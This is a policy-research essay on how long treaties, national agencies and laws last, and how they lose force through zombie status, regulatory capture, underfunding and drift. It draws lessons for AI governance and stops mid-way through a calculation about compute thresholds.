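The NPT initially ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote. If they had chosen another 25 years, they would have had to renew it in about 2020, when relations among the nuclear powers were much worse. New START had a fixed term, so it could expire when relations were bad. But once the NPT was permanent, the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten not to renew it, which had been their best means of pressing the others to disarm.

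They have had little success since. The treaty's members review it about every five years, and the conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed statement. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews. The five recognised nuclear powers cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text.

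A third failure has little direct effect, though the conference's president called it "disastrous". The treaty's obligations continue whether or not diplomats agree on a statement, and reviews also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005. The attacks on Iran are a more serious test, because they may persuade other governments that accepting inspections does not keep them safe. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, thinks verbal support for the treaty remains strong while action to uphold it has been weak.

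The treaty's long life has several explanations. Most countries would rather have no bomb if their neighbours have none, and inspections give them some assurance that the neighbours are complying. Members also gain access to civilian nuclear technology. Some of the countries most able to build weapons, such as Germany and Japan, have relied on American protection instead. Realists can add that the treaty lets five powerful states keep their weapons while forbidding them to nearly everyone else, which gives those states good reason to defend it. A ban on superintelligence that applied equally to the United States and China would not give them that reason.

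Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have also partly fixed a weakness in its inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. In response, the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a stronger inspection agreement in 1997, but countries could choose whether to accept it.

### Why the ozone treaty has lasted

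Every member of the United Nations belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and none has withdrawn. Barrett pointed to the high value of a ban and the trade restrictions, and the structure of the industry also helped. A small number of companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, and the largest producers could sell substitutes. A fund created in 1990 has paid poorer countries to switch.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can update its rules to keep up with the science. Two-thirds of them can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered, and the decision binds all members without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to approve. An AI treaty with a similar procedure could lower its computing threshold as algorithms improved, although a leading state might refuse to sign if others could outvote it.

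The protocol has withstood cheating as well. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical whose production should have ended by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. Scientists took about six years to discover the increase, but the delay was tolerable because ozone damage builds up slowly and the ozone layer can recover once emissions stop. The illegal production was also easier for the Chinese government to stop because it had not sought a strategic advantage from it.

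### Two readings of the record

The hopeful reading is that these treaties last. Of those that have ended, the Washington Naval Treaty was the shortest-lived, and it was in force for 13 years, longer than the 11 years of cooperation that Plan A needs. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, and the NPT has lasted more than 56. The treaties stayed in force through changes of leader and recessions, and some through the collapse of a founding state.

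On the other reading, arms-control treaties fail when rivalry makes them most needed. The naval limits ended before the Pacific war they might have helped to prevent. The United States and Russia stopped exchanging data under New START during their worst crisis in decades, and members near Russia left the mine ban once mines looked useful.

The second reading is closer to what people making a safety declaration have to worry about, but rivalry doesn't rule out agreement. Governments concluded the ABM Treaty during the Vietnam War and the INF Treaty before the Cold War ended. The ABM Treaty ended in a calm period because one side no longer thought the other's restraint was worth its own. Rivalry matters mostly because it changes how both sides judge that exchange at the same time.

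Neither reading can yield a reliable rate. The five treaties that ended or lost the United States had lasted a combined 108 years, which implies a hazard of about 4.6% a year and a 24% chance that a treaty lasts thirty years. Adding the four that continue raises the total to about 282 years, lowers the hazard to 1.8% and raises the thirty-year chance to 59%. The difference comes entirely from which treaties are counted, and people remember treaties for being important, scandalous or unusually successful.

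Lists of treaties in force also omit agreements that failed sooner, which would make the record look worse. The US Senate never approved SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range weapons, and START II never took effect. The United States left the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, which was not a formal treaty, after less than three years, following a change of president.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the treaties. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and today nine do. The NPT probably explains part of the difference, but so do American alliances and the cost of a weapons programme, and Kennedy's figure was a warning rather than a careful forecast. It is similarly unclear why the United States and Russia stayed near New START's limits without inspections after 2023. The treaty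 may still have restrained them, but they may also not have wanted many more warheads at the time.

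## How often national agencies, programmes and laws are ended

Arms-control treaties are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but national governments have founded and closed hundreds of agencies. An AI treaty would depend on such agencies, because states would apply its limits through national law and would need officials to inspect companies. The best data come from the United States, and they can also be used to test Moe's reasoning that founders can protect an agency from opponents who may later run the government.

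### Why agencies once looked immortal

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 175 agencies from 1923, 27 (about 15%) no longer existed by 1973. If the risk was constant, 0.34% of the surviving agencies ended each year, which is just low enough to give an agency a 90% chance of lasting thirty years.

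Later accounts of Kaufman's result use different denominators. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) reports 27 endings among 421 agencies, or 6%. But 246 of those agencies were founded after 1923, and Kaufman included them only if they were still running in 1973, so none of them could have counted as an ending. A footnote in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) gives the more useful figure of about 15% for the agencies that already existed in 1923.

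Even 15% is probably too low for a new agency, because Kaufman's method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Suppose a government founds ten agencies a year for fifty years, and each has a 4% chance of closing every year. A little over 200 of the 500 would exist at the end, and a researcher who looked only at the first and last years would miss the other 300 or so. Many agencies in the 1923 group had also already survived their early years, when weak agencies tend to close. Kaufman also studied only agencies inside executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

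### Agencies founded since 1946

Lewis avoided most of these problems by following agencies from their founding. He used the government's official directory to list those created between 1946 and 1997, including those that had since closed. His main model covers 423 agencies over 6,477 agency-years, with 251 endings. This is a rate of 3.9% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's. At a constant 3.9%, an agency has a 67% chance of lasting ten years and a 30% chance of lasting thirty.

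The article says that 62% of 426 agencies ended, but 251 endings out of 426 is 59%. Lewis later counted 250 endings among 423 agencies, which is also 59%.

These figures overstate how often the government stopped doing something. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it closed, or if its name, place in government and functions all changed. An ended agency's work usually continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining duties. The creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration strengthened federal drug policing, but it counts as four endings because the new agency replaced four others.

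Some closures did remove expertise that the government had chosen to build. The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, advised Congress on the effects of new technology. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995, officially to save money, though many Republicans also resented its work on subjects such as health care. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration broke up the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had annoyed members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and offended southern conservatives with a survey in Mississippi. An AI testing body could also make enemies by publishing results that a company or ministry disliked.

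Lewis excluded advisory bodies and most research institutions, so his rate applies better to an AI regulator than to a safety institute. His data also end in 1997, so the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency would appear in them as a surviving agency with no end date. The United States founded that agency in 1961 to work on arms control agreements, which an AI treaty would resemble, and merged it into the State Department in 1999.

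### When an agency's opponents win

To find out what puts agencies at risk of being ended, Lewis used the same kind of proportional hazards model that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni applied to international organisations. The multiples and ranges below are calculated from his coefficients and standard errors.

| Condition | Hazard multiple | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the founding | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
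| House majority from a different party than at the founding | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Same party holds the presidency and Congress | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| War | 2.6 | 1.9 to 3.6 |
| Congress created the agency by statute | 0.48 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Founders meant the agency to be temporary | 3.7 | 1.9 to 7.0 |

An unfriendly president, meaning one from the other party, raises an agency's hazard of being ended by about 67%. American agencies often operate under one. The agencies in the data spent about 46% of their years under such a president, and the White House changed party at five of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024.

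The risk is greatest after a full reversal, when an agency founded while one party controlled the presidency and Congress faces a government in which the other party controls both. Lewis puts the increase in hazard at 236%. He seems to have added the separate percentages together, but effects in this kind of model multiply. The coefficients in his second model, which includes an extra term for a full reversal, give

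$$e^{-0.14+0.41+0.56+0.75}=e^{1.58}\approx 4.9$$

A full reversal increases the hazard of closure by about 385%, partly because unified government makes closing any agency easier. The hazard is about 2.8 times as high after a full reversal as under unified government by the founders' own party.

The effect of war is harder to apply to AI. Lewis attributes it to presidents rearranging the government to mobilise for a conflict. For much of the period, Congress let them submit reorganisation plans that took effect unless it objected, but that authority lapsed in the 1980s. His war years also include 1965 to 1975, when domestic policy changed greatly, so the estimate may reflect more than the Vietnam War. A conflict over AI might well lead a president to move an AI regulator under military control, but these data can't show how likely that is.

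### Building an agency to last

Agencies created by statute were ended at about half the rate of agencies that presidents or departments created on their own authority. Ending a statutory agency normally requires a new law, while a president can often undo an executive order alone. A statute offers the least protection when the opposing party takes full control of government, because the new majority can pass that law.

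In his later study, Lewis examined other ways of limiting a president's control. Congress can give an agency's leaders fixed terms, require a commission to include members of both parties, or exempt an agency's budget request from the usual White House review. He used a model in which the logarithm of an agency's lifetime follows a normal distribution. The probability of surviving $t$ years is then

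$$S(t)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{1.39}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A baseline agency has $\mu=2.26$, and each feature adds or subtracts an amount. A statute adds 0.49, for example, while having a commission at the top subtracts 0.69. The next table uses his coefficients to estimate the prospects of four possible designs. The three regulators also have their own line in the federal budget.

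| Design | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Small office under executive authority, no regulatory powers | 49% | 21% |
| Statutory regulator under a single head | 86% | 61% |
| Statutory regulatory commission, no fixed terms or party balance | 71% | 41% |
| Statutory regulatory commission with fixed terms and party balance | 96% | 82% |

An agency's odds of survival appear to vary greatly with its design. Holding other features at their averages, Lewis estimated that 48% of regulatory agencies survive fifty years, compared with 25% of other agencies. Commissions without special protection did badly, perhaps because presidents regarded them as slow and inefficient.

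Some of the apparent benefit of protection could have other causes. Congress may protect agencies that already have wide support and would have lasted anyway. Lewis adjusted for the type of work an agency did and for divided government at its founding, but he had no direct measure of support. Only 23 agencies had party-balancing rules, and the evidence for fixed terms is weak.

The result for budget exemptions is the least reliable. Exempt agencies had almost a 60% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20% for the rest. But some agencies gained the exemption after their founding, which required them to survive until then. Lewis also used a former budget official's list to identify current exemptions, but searched founding statutes for those of closed agencies, so he could have missed exemptions that came later. Both problems would make exemptions look more protective than they are.

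Lewis argues that protected agencies last mainly because Congress likes what they do. Presidents' views swing widely between administrations, while the views of the typical member of Congress change slowly, so an agency that a president can't easily redirect tends to stay close to what Congress wants. He assumes this rather than measuring agencies' policies. If he is right, protection from the president does little to help an agency that Congress turns against. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, for example, even though the office was exempt from White House budget review.

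A protected agency can also survive while changing direction. Lewis cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that new presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments.

### The dangerous early years

Age affects the risk of closure differently for national agencies than for international organisations. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk rises during an agency's first few years and then falls. They used nearly the same data, but without temporary agencies, and counted 227 endings among 398 agencies.

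In their explanation, a politician can't directly observe how good an agency is, and learns from failures such as scandals and accidents, which occur rarely and at random. Closing the agency is difficult and practically irreversible, so there is value in waiting for more evidence. Even a bad agency is usually safe at first because it has had little time to fail. After several years, the worst agencies have failed often enough that the expected harm from keeping them outweighs the difficulty of replacing them and the value of waiting. Most agencies that survive this stage have proved reliable, and some may never close.

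One of the curves that Carpenter and Lewis fitted gives the hazard at age $t$ as

$$h(t)=\frac{\theta p(\theta t)^{p-1}}{1+(\theta t)^p}$$

Here $1/\theta$ is the median lifetime. The estimate implies a $p$ of about 1.35, so the hazard starts at zero and peaks at $(p-1)^{1/p}$, or 46%, of the median lifetime. For agencies with a median lifetime of 12 years, the peak comes after about five and a half years. If $p$ were 1 or less, the hazard would fall from the start.

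The evidence that the risk of closure eventually falls as agencies age is stronger than the evidence that it first rises. In separate estimates for each year, the odds of closure were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. There was stronger evidence that the risk was higher in the fifth year than in the ninth, tenth, thirteenth, fourteenth and sixteenth. The article gives the peak as five years in its abstract but twelve in its conclusion. The risk may fall partly because fragile agencies close first, as with international organisations.

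Governments founded the first AI safety institutes in late 2023, so those institutes are only now reaching the ages at which termination was most likely in this record. Surviving two or three years is therefore weak evidence that an AI agency will last. A longer record could also be ambiguous, because an agency meant to prevent very rare disasters can look successful for decades even if it is ineffective.

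A failure can end the agency that was supposed to prevent it. After a wave of bankruptcies among American savings banks, Congress abolished their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, in 1989 and divided its work among other bodies, including a new Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress closed that office too after the 2008 financial crisis. The banks had a regulator throughout, but both times Congress replaced it only after the harm had occurred.

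### Deficits and unemployment

Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large. They attribute this to the initial costs of closing an agency, such as severance pay, relocation and deals with the agency's supporters. Closing an agency can also save very little if its work has to continue. When Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, its secretary cited an estimate that a similar proposal under President Reagan would have saved only $3.5 million.

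Higher unemployment, however, made closures more likely. A slump usually raises both the deficit and unemployment, so the two effects have to be combined. In the hazard model, each extra billion dollars of deficit (in 1995 dollars) multiplies the risk by $e^{-0.004}$, and each extra percentage point of unemployment multiplies it by $e^{0.19}$. Suppose a recession adds \$200 billion to the deficit and four points to unemployment. The risk changes by a factor of

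$$e^{-0.004\times200+0.19\times4}=e^{-0.04}\approx0.96$$

The two effects almost cancel, so the overall effect is weaker than the protection crises give international economic organisations. There is little reason to expect a slump either to save an AI agency or to close it.

The deficit result is also fragile. Surpluses may coincide with ambitious reforms in which a large new agency replaces several small ones. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies, the effect shrank and lost statistical significance in the hazard model. The federal deficit in 2025 was about $1.8 trillion, several times the largest they studied even after adjusting for inflation, and the government still closed a major agency that year.

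### Laws usually outlast agencies

An agency's work often continues under another body, so the survival of laws and programmes may be a better guide to whether protection lasts. Programmes, like agencies, are at risk from political opponents. In *After Enactment* (2010), the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied US domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. They found that Congress was more likely to cut or end a programme the more its party composition differed from that of the Congress that had created the programme.

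It's hard to tell from such records how much difference passing a law makes. A popular law may last because it is popular, and if it had failed, supporters might have passed it a few years later. According to Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff got round this problem by tracing more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900.

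A measure that wins 50.1% of the vote has almost the same support as one that wins 49.9%, but only the first becomes law. If small accidents, such as the weather on polling day, decide which side of the line a measure falls on, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Any later difference between them is then probably an effect of passing. The method, called regression discontinuity, estimates

$$\tau=\lim_{v\downarrow 50}E[Y\mid v]-\lim_{v\uparrow 50}E[Y\mid v]$$

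where $v$ is the percentage voting yes and $Y$ is 1 if the policy is in force a given number of years later, and 0 if it isn't. Lewis's comparison between statutory agencies and others has no such safeguard, since Congress may choose the sturdier agencies for legislation.

Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. He found similar persistence in legislation by Congress and the states, and in referendums abroad.

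The 40 points are the difference between the share of narrowly passed policies in force a century later and the share of narrowly failed ones. The two shares could be 80% and 40%, for example, or 50% and 10%. Since the second share can't be below zero, at least 40% of the policies that narrowly passed must have been in force a century later. If policies ended at a constant rate and 40% were left after a hundred years, the rate would be about 0.9% a year. These policies therefore appear to have lasted much longer than federal agencies, although some may have lapsed and returned in between.

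The result also means policies that narrowly fail often stay out of force for decades, which supports Keohane's view that an arrangement is harder to restore than to keep. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found more second chances in a narrower area, close votes on land preservation in American towns. Towns that narrowly rejected a measure later held about 0.5 more referendums than towns that narrowly passed one, and passed about 0.28 more. On average, these later wins made up for a little over a quarter of the initial loss.

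An AI law could be less durable than these state policies. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when they attracted more public interest or directly affected more people, and AI limits would probably do both. Passing a widely popular law would also make less difference, because it would probably have passed eventually, though this doesn't make the law itself less likely to last. In his simulation, the effect of passage after a century was about 25% smaller for policies with more than 55% support.

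Constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws, but governments often replace them. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), studied constitutions since 1789 and estimated that half end within 19 years, with the American one a rare exception. They found that constitutions lasted longer if they were detailed, easy to amend and drafted with the participation of many groups. The benefit of easy amendment suggests that a founder who tries to make a rule unchangeable may encourage later governments to discard the whole arrangement. Debre and Dijkstra, however, found that amendment clauses made no detectable difference to how long international organisations lasted.

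The following figures treat each hazard as constant, which is a rough assumption for all four records.

| Record | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies existing in 1923 (Kaufman) | 0.34% | 90% |
| US agencies founded 1946–1997 (Lewis) | 3.9% | 30% |
| National constitutions (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) | 3.6% | 33% |
| State policies after close votes (Freitas-Groff) | below 0.9% | above 76% |

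The last row is the most encouraging for an AI law, but a law can remain in force after the agency that enforced it is gone. A limit on computing power, for example, would not protect anyone if no inspectors were left to check compliance.

### USAID and the independent commissions

The largest recent closure in the United States was that of the Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. President Kennedy created it by executive order in 1961, and Congress recognised it in statute in 1998. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump froze foreign aid. By March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced the cancellation of 83% of the agency's programmes. The State Department took over what remained on 1 July, although Congress had not passed a law to abolish the agency.

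USAID's history fits Lewis's account of political risk in one respect, since Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress when Kennedy founded it and Republicans controlled both in 2025. But the agency had survived eight earlier changes of party in the White House, including the one that began Trump's first term. It had also survived Republican control of the presidency and both chambers from 2003 to 2006 and in 2017 and 2018. An attempt to close it in 2001, which Lewis mentions, had failed. USAID was 64 years old in 2025, and few agencies would have looked safer judged by age.

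The closure also shows that a statute gives an agency only limited protection. People usually expect statutory agencies to last because a president needs Congress to end one. In 2025 the administration stopped the payments and dismissed the staff without waiting for Congress. A federal judge found in March that the shutdown had probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. Even a final ruling against the government could not quickly have restored an agency whose staff had dispersed and whose partner organisations had closed their projects.

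Fixed terms also protect officials less than they used to. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and protects consumers. The commission's statute allows a president to remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. Slaughter sued, and a lower court ordered her reinstatement. In September the Supreme Court let the president keep her out of office while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In December it heard arguments on whether to overrule the 1935 decision and whether courts may reinstate a dismissed official at all.

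The September order matters whatever the final judgment, because a commissioner can't protect the commission's independence while out of office. The Court had already allowed similar removals from the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, both on Lewis's list of specially protected agencies. His survival estimates come from decades in which presidents mostly respected such protections.

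In his model, a statutory regulatory commission with fixed terms and party balance has an 82% chance of lasting thirty years, compared with 41% for one without either. If a president can dismiss commissioners at will, 41% may be the better estimate for a new AI commission, and a regulator under a single head, with an estimated 61% chance, might be the safer design. This assumes that fixed terms and party balance caused the difference between the two types of commission.

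### Other countries, including China

Closing an agency is unusually difficult in the United States because the president and the two chambers of Congress often disagree. In a parliamentary system with two main parties, one election can give an agency's opponents control of both the government and the legislature. Every change of party then resembles the full reversal that was most dangerous to agencies in Lewis's data. Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, whom Lewis cites, argue that parties in such systems instead protect their policies by spreading benefits widely and helping the beneficiaries organise, so that a later government would lose support if it reversed course. This approach is poorly suited to AI limits, because few voters will be grateful for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

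A British prime minister can merge or abolish departments without passing a new law, and departments can disappear even when the governing party stays the same. The Department of Energy and Climate Change, founded in 2008, lasted until 2016, and its successor lasted until 2023. Both times, a new Conservative prime minister reorganised departments inherited from an earlier one. The Climate Change Act of 2008, which commits Britain to cutting emissions, survived both reorganisations. This fits the American pattern in which laws outlast the bodies responsible for them.

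Parties don't alternate in power in China, so the main cause of agency closures that Lewis identified doesn't exist there in the same form. But Chinese agencies have no separate branch of government to protect them, and the leadership reorganises ministries about every five years. China created a banking regulator in 2003, merged it with the insurance regulator in 2018 and replaced the combined body in 2023, though banking supervision continued throughout. China's current constitution, adopted in 1982, is its fourth since 1949.

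An American hazard rate can't simply be applied to Chinese agencies. A Chinese AI regulator might be very secure as long as the top leadership wanted it, since no election could give its opponents power. If the leadership changed its mind, there would be no opposing legislature to protect the regulator, and it would have no realistic prospect of winning in court. Foreign governments might also get little warning, because officials would debate its future mostly in private.

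## Institutions that survive while their protection weakens

An agency or treaty counts as surviving until it closes, even if it stopped protecting people years earlier, so survival rates overstate how long protection lasts by an unknown amount. Researchers have studied how international organisations begin and end, but *Are international organisations in decline?* (Debre, 2022) points out that they have not systematically examined any decline in between.

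### Zombie organisations

The political scientist Julia Gray made one of the few attempts to measure how well organisations work. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), she followed 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She calls some of them zombies because they keep their offices open but make little progress towards their goals.

All 70 aimed to create at least a free-trade area, so Gray could judge them by how much their members traded with each other. She compared actual trade with the prediction of a gravity model, which economists use to estimate how much two countries would normally trade:

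$$\ln T_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln Y_i+\beta_2\ln Y_j+\beta_3\ln D_{ij}+\beta_4X_{ij}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the trade between countries $i$ and $j$, $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ are the sizes of their economies, and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between their capitals. $X_{ij}$ stands for a shared language, border or colonial past. Gray added up the gaps between actual and predicted trade for every pair of members, then used a yearbook to check whether the organisation was still active.

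| State | Activity that year | Members' trade | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | At least one meeting | At or above the prediction | 52% |
| Zombie | Still listed or meeting | Below the prediction | 38% |
| Dead | Missing from the yearbook or listed as inactive | Any level | 10% |

The shares combine all the years, and an organisation's state can change over time. The Arab Maghreb Union in North Africa became a zombie in 1994, when its leaders stopped meeting, and was alive again by 2013. Of the organisations that still existed, about 42% were zombies. If the same share applied to an AI body with a 90% chance of existing in thirty years, its chance of both existing and working would be about 52%.

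That share is very rough. A gravity model describes average trade, so about half of all groups of countries might fall below its prediction even if membership made no difference. Gray's classification does agree closely with other researchers' ratings of the same organisations, but it ignores useful work outside trade. For example, the Economic Community of West African States never freed much trade, yet after 1990 it developed what many observers consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

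Gray expected organisations to do well if they could hire good staff and let them act. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the extra amount the US State Department pays employees in difficult cities. Organisations in more attractive cities were more often alive, as were those whose staff had more real autonomy. At the hardship level of Georgetown, Guyana, where the Caribbean Community has its headquarters, an otherwise average organisation was about as likely to be a zombie as alive. Guyana was relatively prosperous when governments chose Georgetown, so they didn't put the headquarters there to make the organisation fail. The link with autonomy is harder to interpret, because governments may give more freedom to organisations that already work well.

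Older organisations are less likely to close, but age made no clear difference to whether an organisation was a zombie. An AI body in its fortieth year would probably stay open, but its age would be little reason to think it was still effective.

### Capture by the regulated industry

A regulator can also be busy and well funded while serving the companies it regulates. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Companies seldom need bribes to do this. Officials may hope to work for them later, or may adopt the industry's views so fully that they sincerely think they are serving the public.

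In an 1892 letter, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" more and more as it aged. If regulators in general did this, they would become less useful as they became harder to close. But Carpenter and Moss note that scholars have treated Olney's letter as proof of capture when it is only a prediction by an interested party.

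The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a better-documented case. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It later made the software more powerful, and it persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

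After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, so it isn't a neutral source, but later investigations also found serious failures at Boeing and the FAA. Krisher (2020), in *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for ‘horrific culmination’ of failures*, reported that the committee doubted whether Boeing or the FAA would make significant changes.

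Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if there were a clear account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and industry action that plausibly caused the shift. The case easily meets the first two conditions, but the third is less certain. Congress had itself encouraged the FAA to delegate more work. Boeing also withheld information that might have changed the agency's decisions, and deceiving a regulator does not by itself amount to capturing it.

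The American offshore drilling regulator raises a similar doubt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, many commentators said the industry had captured the regulator, and the government broke it up. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* cites research by Christopher Carrigan, who found that the industry influenced the agency, but that voters and elected politicians had also favoured the industry and given the agency potentially incompatible aims.

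An AI regulator would be vulnerable to industry influence even if nobody tried to corrupt it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that officials overseeing a complex industry may need its information so badly that their decisions favour it, even when they are trying to serve the public. AI companies know far more about their unreleased models than any government does, and they can usually pay experts much more. McCarty adds that regulation biased in this way can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

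### How far people can prevent capture

Capture varies greatly between agencies, which is the best reason to think that people can limit it. Moss and Carpenter cite Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison of three American public health agencies with the firearms regulator. The health agencies had kept more independence from industry, partly because they had built up their own scientific expertise.

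Public scrutiny also seems to help. In 1980, after national news coverage of the chemicals buried at Love Canal, Congress overrode fierce objections from the chemical industry and created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic waste. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that mine safety regulators became more aggressive after highly publicised disasters. In both cases, though, the scrutiny depended on visible harm, so it would come too late for an irreversible AI catastrophe. Smaller accidents could prompt scrutiny in time, but only if governments didn't keep them secret for national security reasons.

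Courts can reject decisions that rest on weak evidence, but only if someone with the legal right to sue does so. Agencies can appoint staff to argue against the prevailing view, or seek evidence from academics and local officials. The advice on dividing power between several regulators is less clear. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argue that this makes collusion with industry harder, but McCarty's reasoning suggests that it could leave each regulator less expert and more dependent on the companies.

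Moss and Carpenter suspect that most capture is weak, meaning that the regulation still does more good than harm. If regulation brings benefits $B$, costs $K$ and a loss $C$ from capture, and must bring a net gain of at least $\eta$ to be worth having, capture is strong when

$$B-K-C<\eta$$

With $B=100$, $K=30$ and $\eta=0$, capture is weak as long as it reduces $B$ by less than 70. This is reassuring for food inspection, where a favour to one company leaves the others under control. But if a single exempt AI developer could cause a global catastrophe, one favour might remove nearly all of $B$, so the result is less reassuring for AI.

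The evidence comes mainly from American case studies, and researchers can't randomly choose which agencies are scrutinised. In *The Possibility of Preventing Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) conclude only that capture is not universal and that people can prevent at least some of it.

### Hollowing

A government may need a new law to close an agency, but it can often weaken the agency without one by cutting its budget, leaving posts empty or sending inspectors out less often. Gray describes how this happens in international organisations, where members stop paying their dues and send fewer and more junior delegates, until the organisation can't hire staff or hold a meeting where anyone has the authority to decide.

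The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, is an unusually well-documented example of an institution that survived while the protection it provides weakened. *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* (Congressional Budget Office, 2020) compares the agency in 2010 and 2018.

| Measure | Change, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|
| Budget, after inflation | −20% |
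| Total staff | −22% |
| Enforcement staff | about −30% |
| Share of individual tax returns examined | −46% |
| Share of corporate tax returns examined | −37% |

The IRS traces its history to 1862, and a study of survival would record no change in it over those eight years. Taxpayers still had to obey the law, but the share of individual returns the IRS examined fell by almost half. The number of staff is therefore a poor guide to how much checking an agency does. In 2022 Congress approved about $80 billion in extra funding over ten years, then took much of it back. In 2025 the IRS lost roughly a quarter of its workforce in a few months.

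A cut of this size could undo an AI agreement. In the first repeated-game example, a state complied as long as inspectors had at least an 11.1% yearly chance of catching it cheating. If that chance started at 20% and fell by 46%, to 10.8%, the state would gain by cheating. Gradual cuts could therefore cause a sudden loss of protection.

### Drift

A rule can also lose its effect when its enforcers are neither captured nor underfunded. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) defines drift as a change in what a policy does without a significant change in its structure. Hacker developed the idea to explain why Americans had become less protected against illness and loss of income even though most US social programmes had survived.

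One of his examples is a 1974 law on workplace benefits. A clause that few people noticed exempted health plans from state regulation if employers paid for them directly. At the time, independent insurers ran most plans and pooled the risks of many firms. Many companies then began funding their own plans to escape regulation. As more Americans went without insurance, states tried to extend coverage, but the exemption hindered them. To keep their advantage, employers only had to stop Congress from amending the clause.

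Drift can be deliberate. Hacker expects drift where officials have little discretion over a policy and legislators find the policy hard to amend. A numerical limit in a treaty would meet both conditions if every member had to agree to change it. Officials with more discretion can instead turn an institution to new purposes, as has already happened to some AI institutes. The political scientists Galvin and Hacker add that drift creates new interests and alliances, which then shape any attempt at reform. For example, companies whose business relied on training models just below a limit would have good reason to oppose lowering it.

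### A computing threshold over five years

Suppose a law requires a licence for any training run that uses more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, the figure in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Legislators choose it because a model with some dangerous ability needs that much computation to train. If algorithms become $g$ times more efficient each year, the computation needed after $t$ years is

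$$C(t)=\frac{10^{26}}{g^{\,t}}$$

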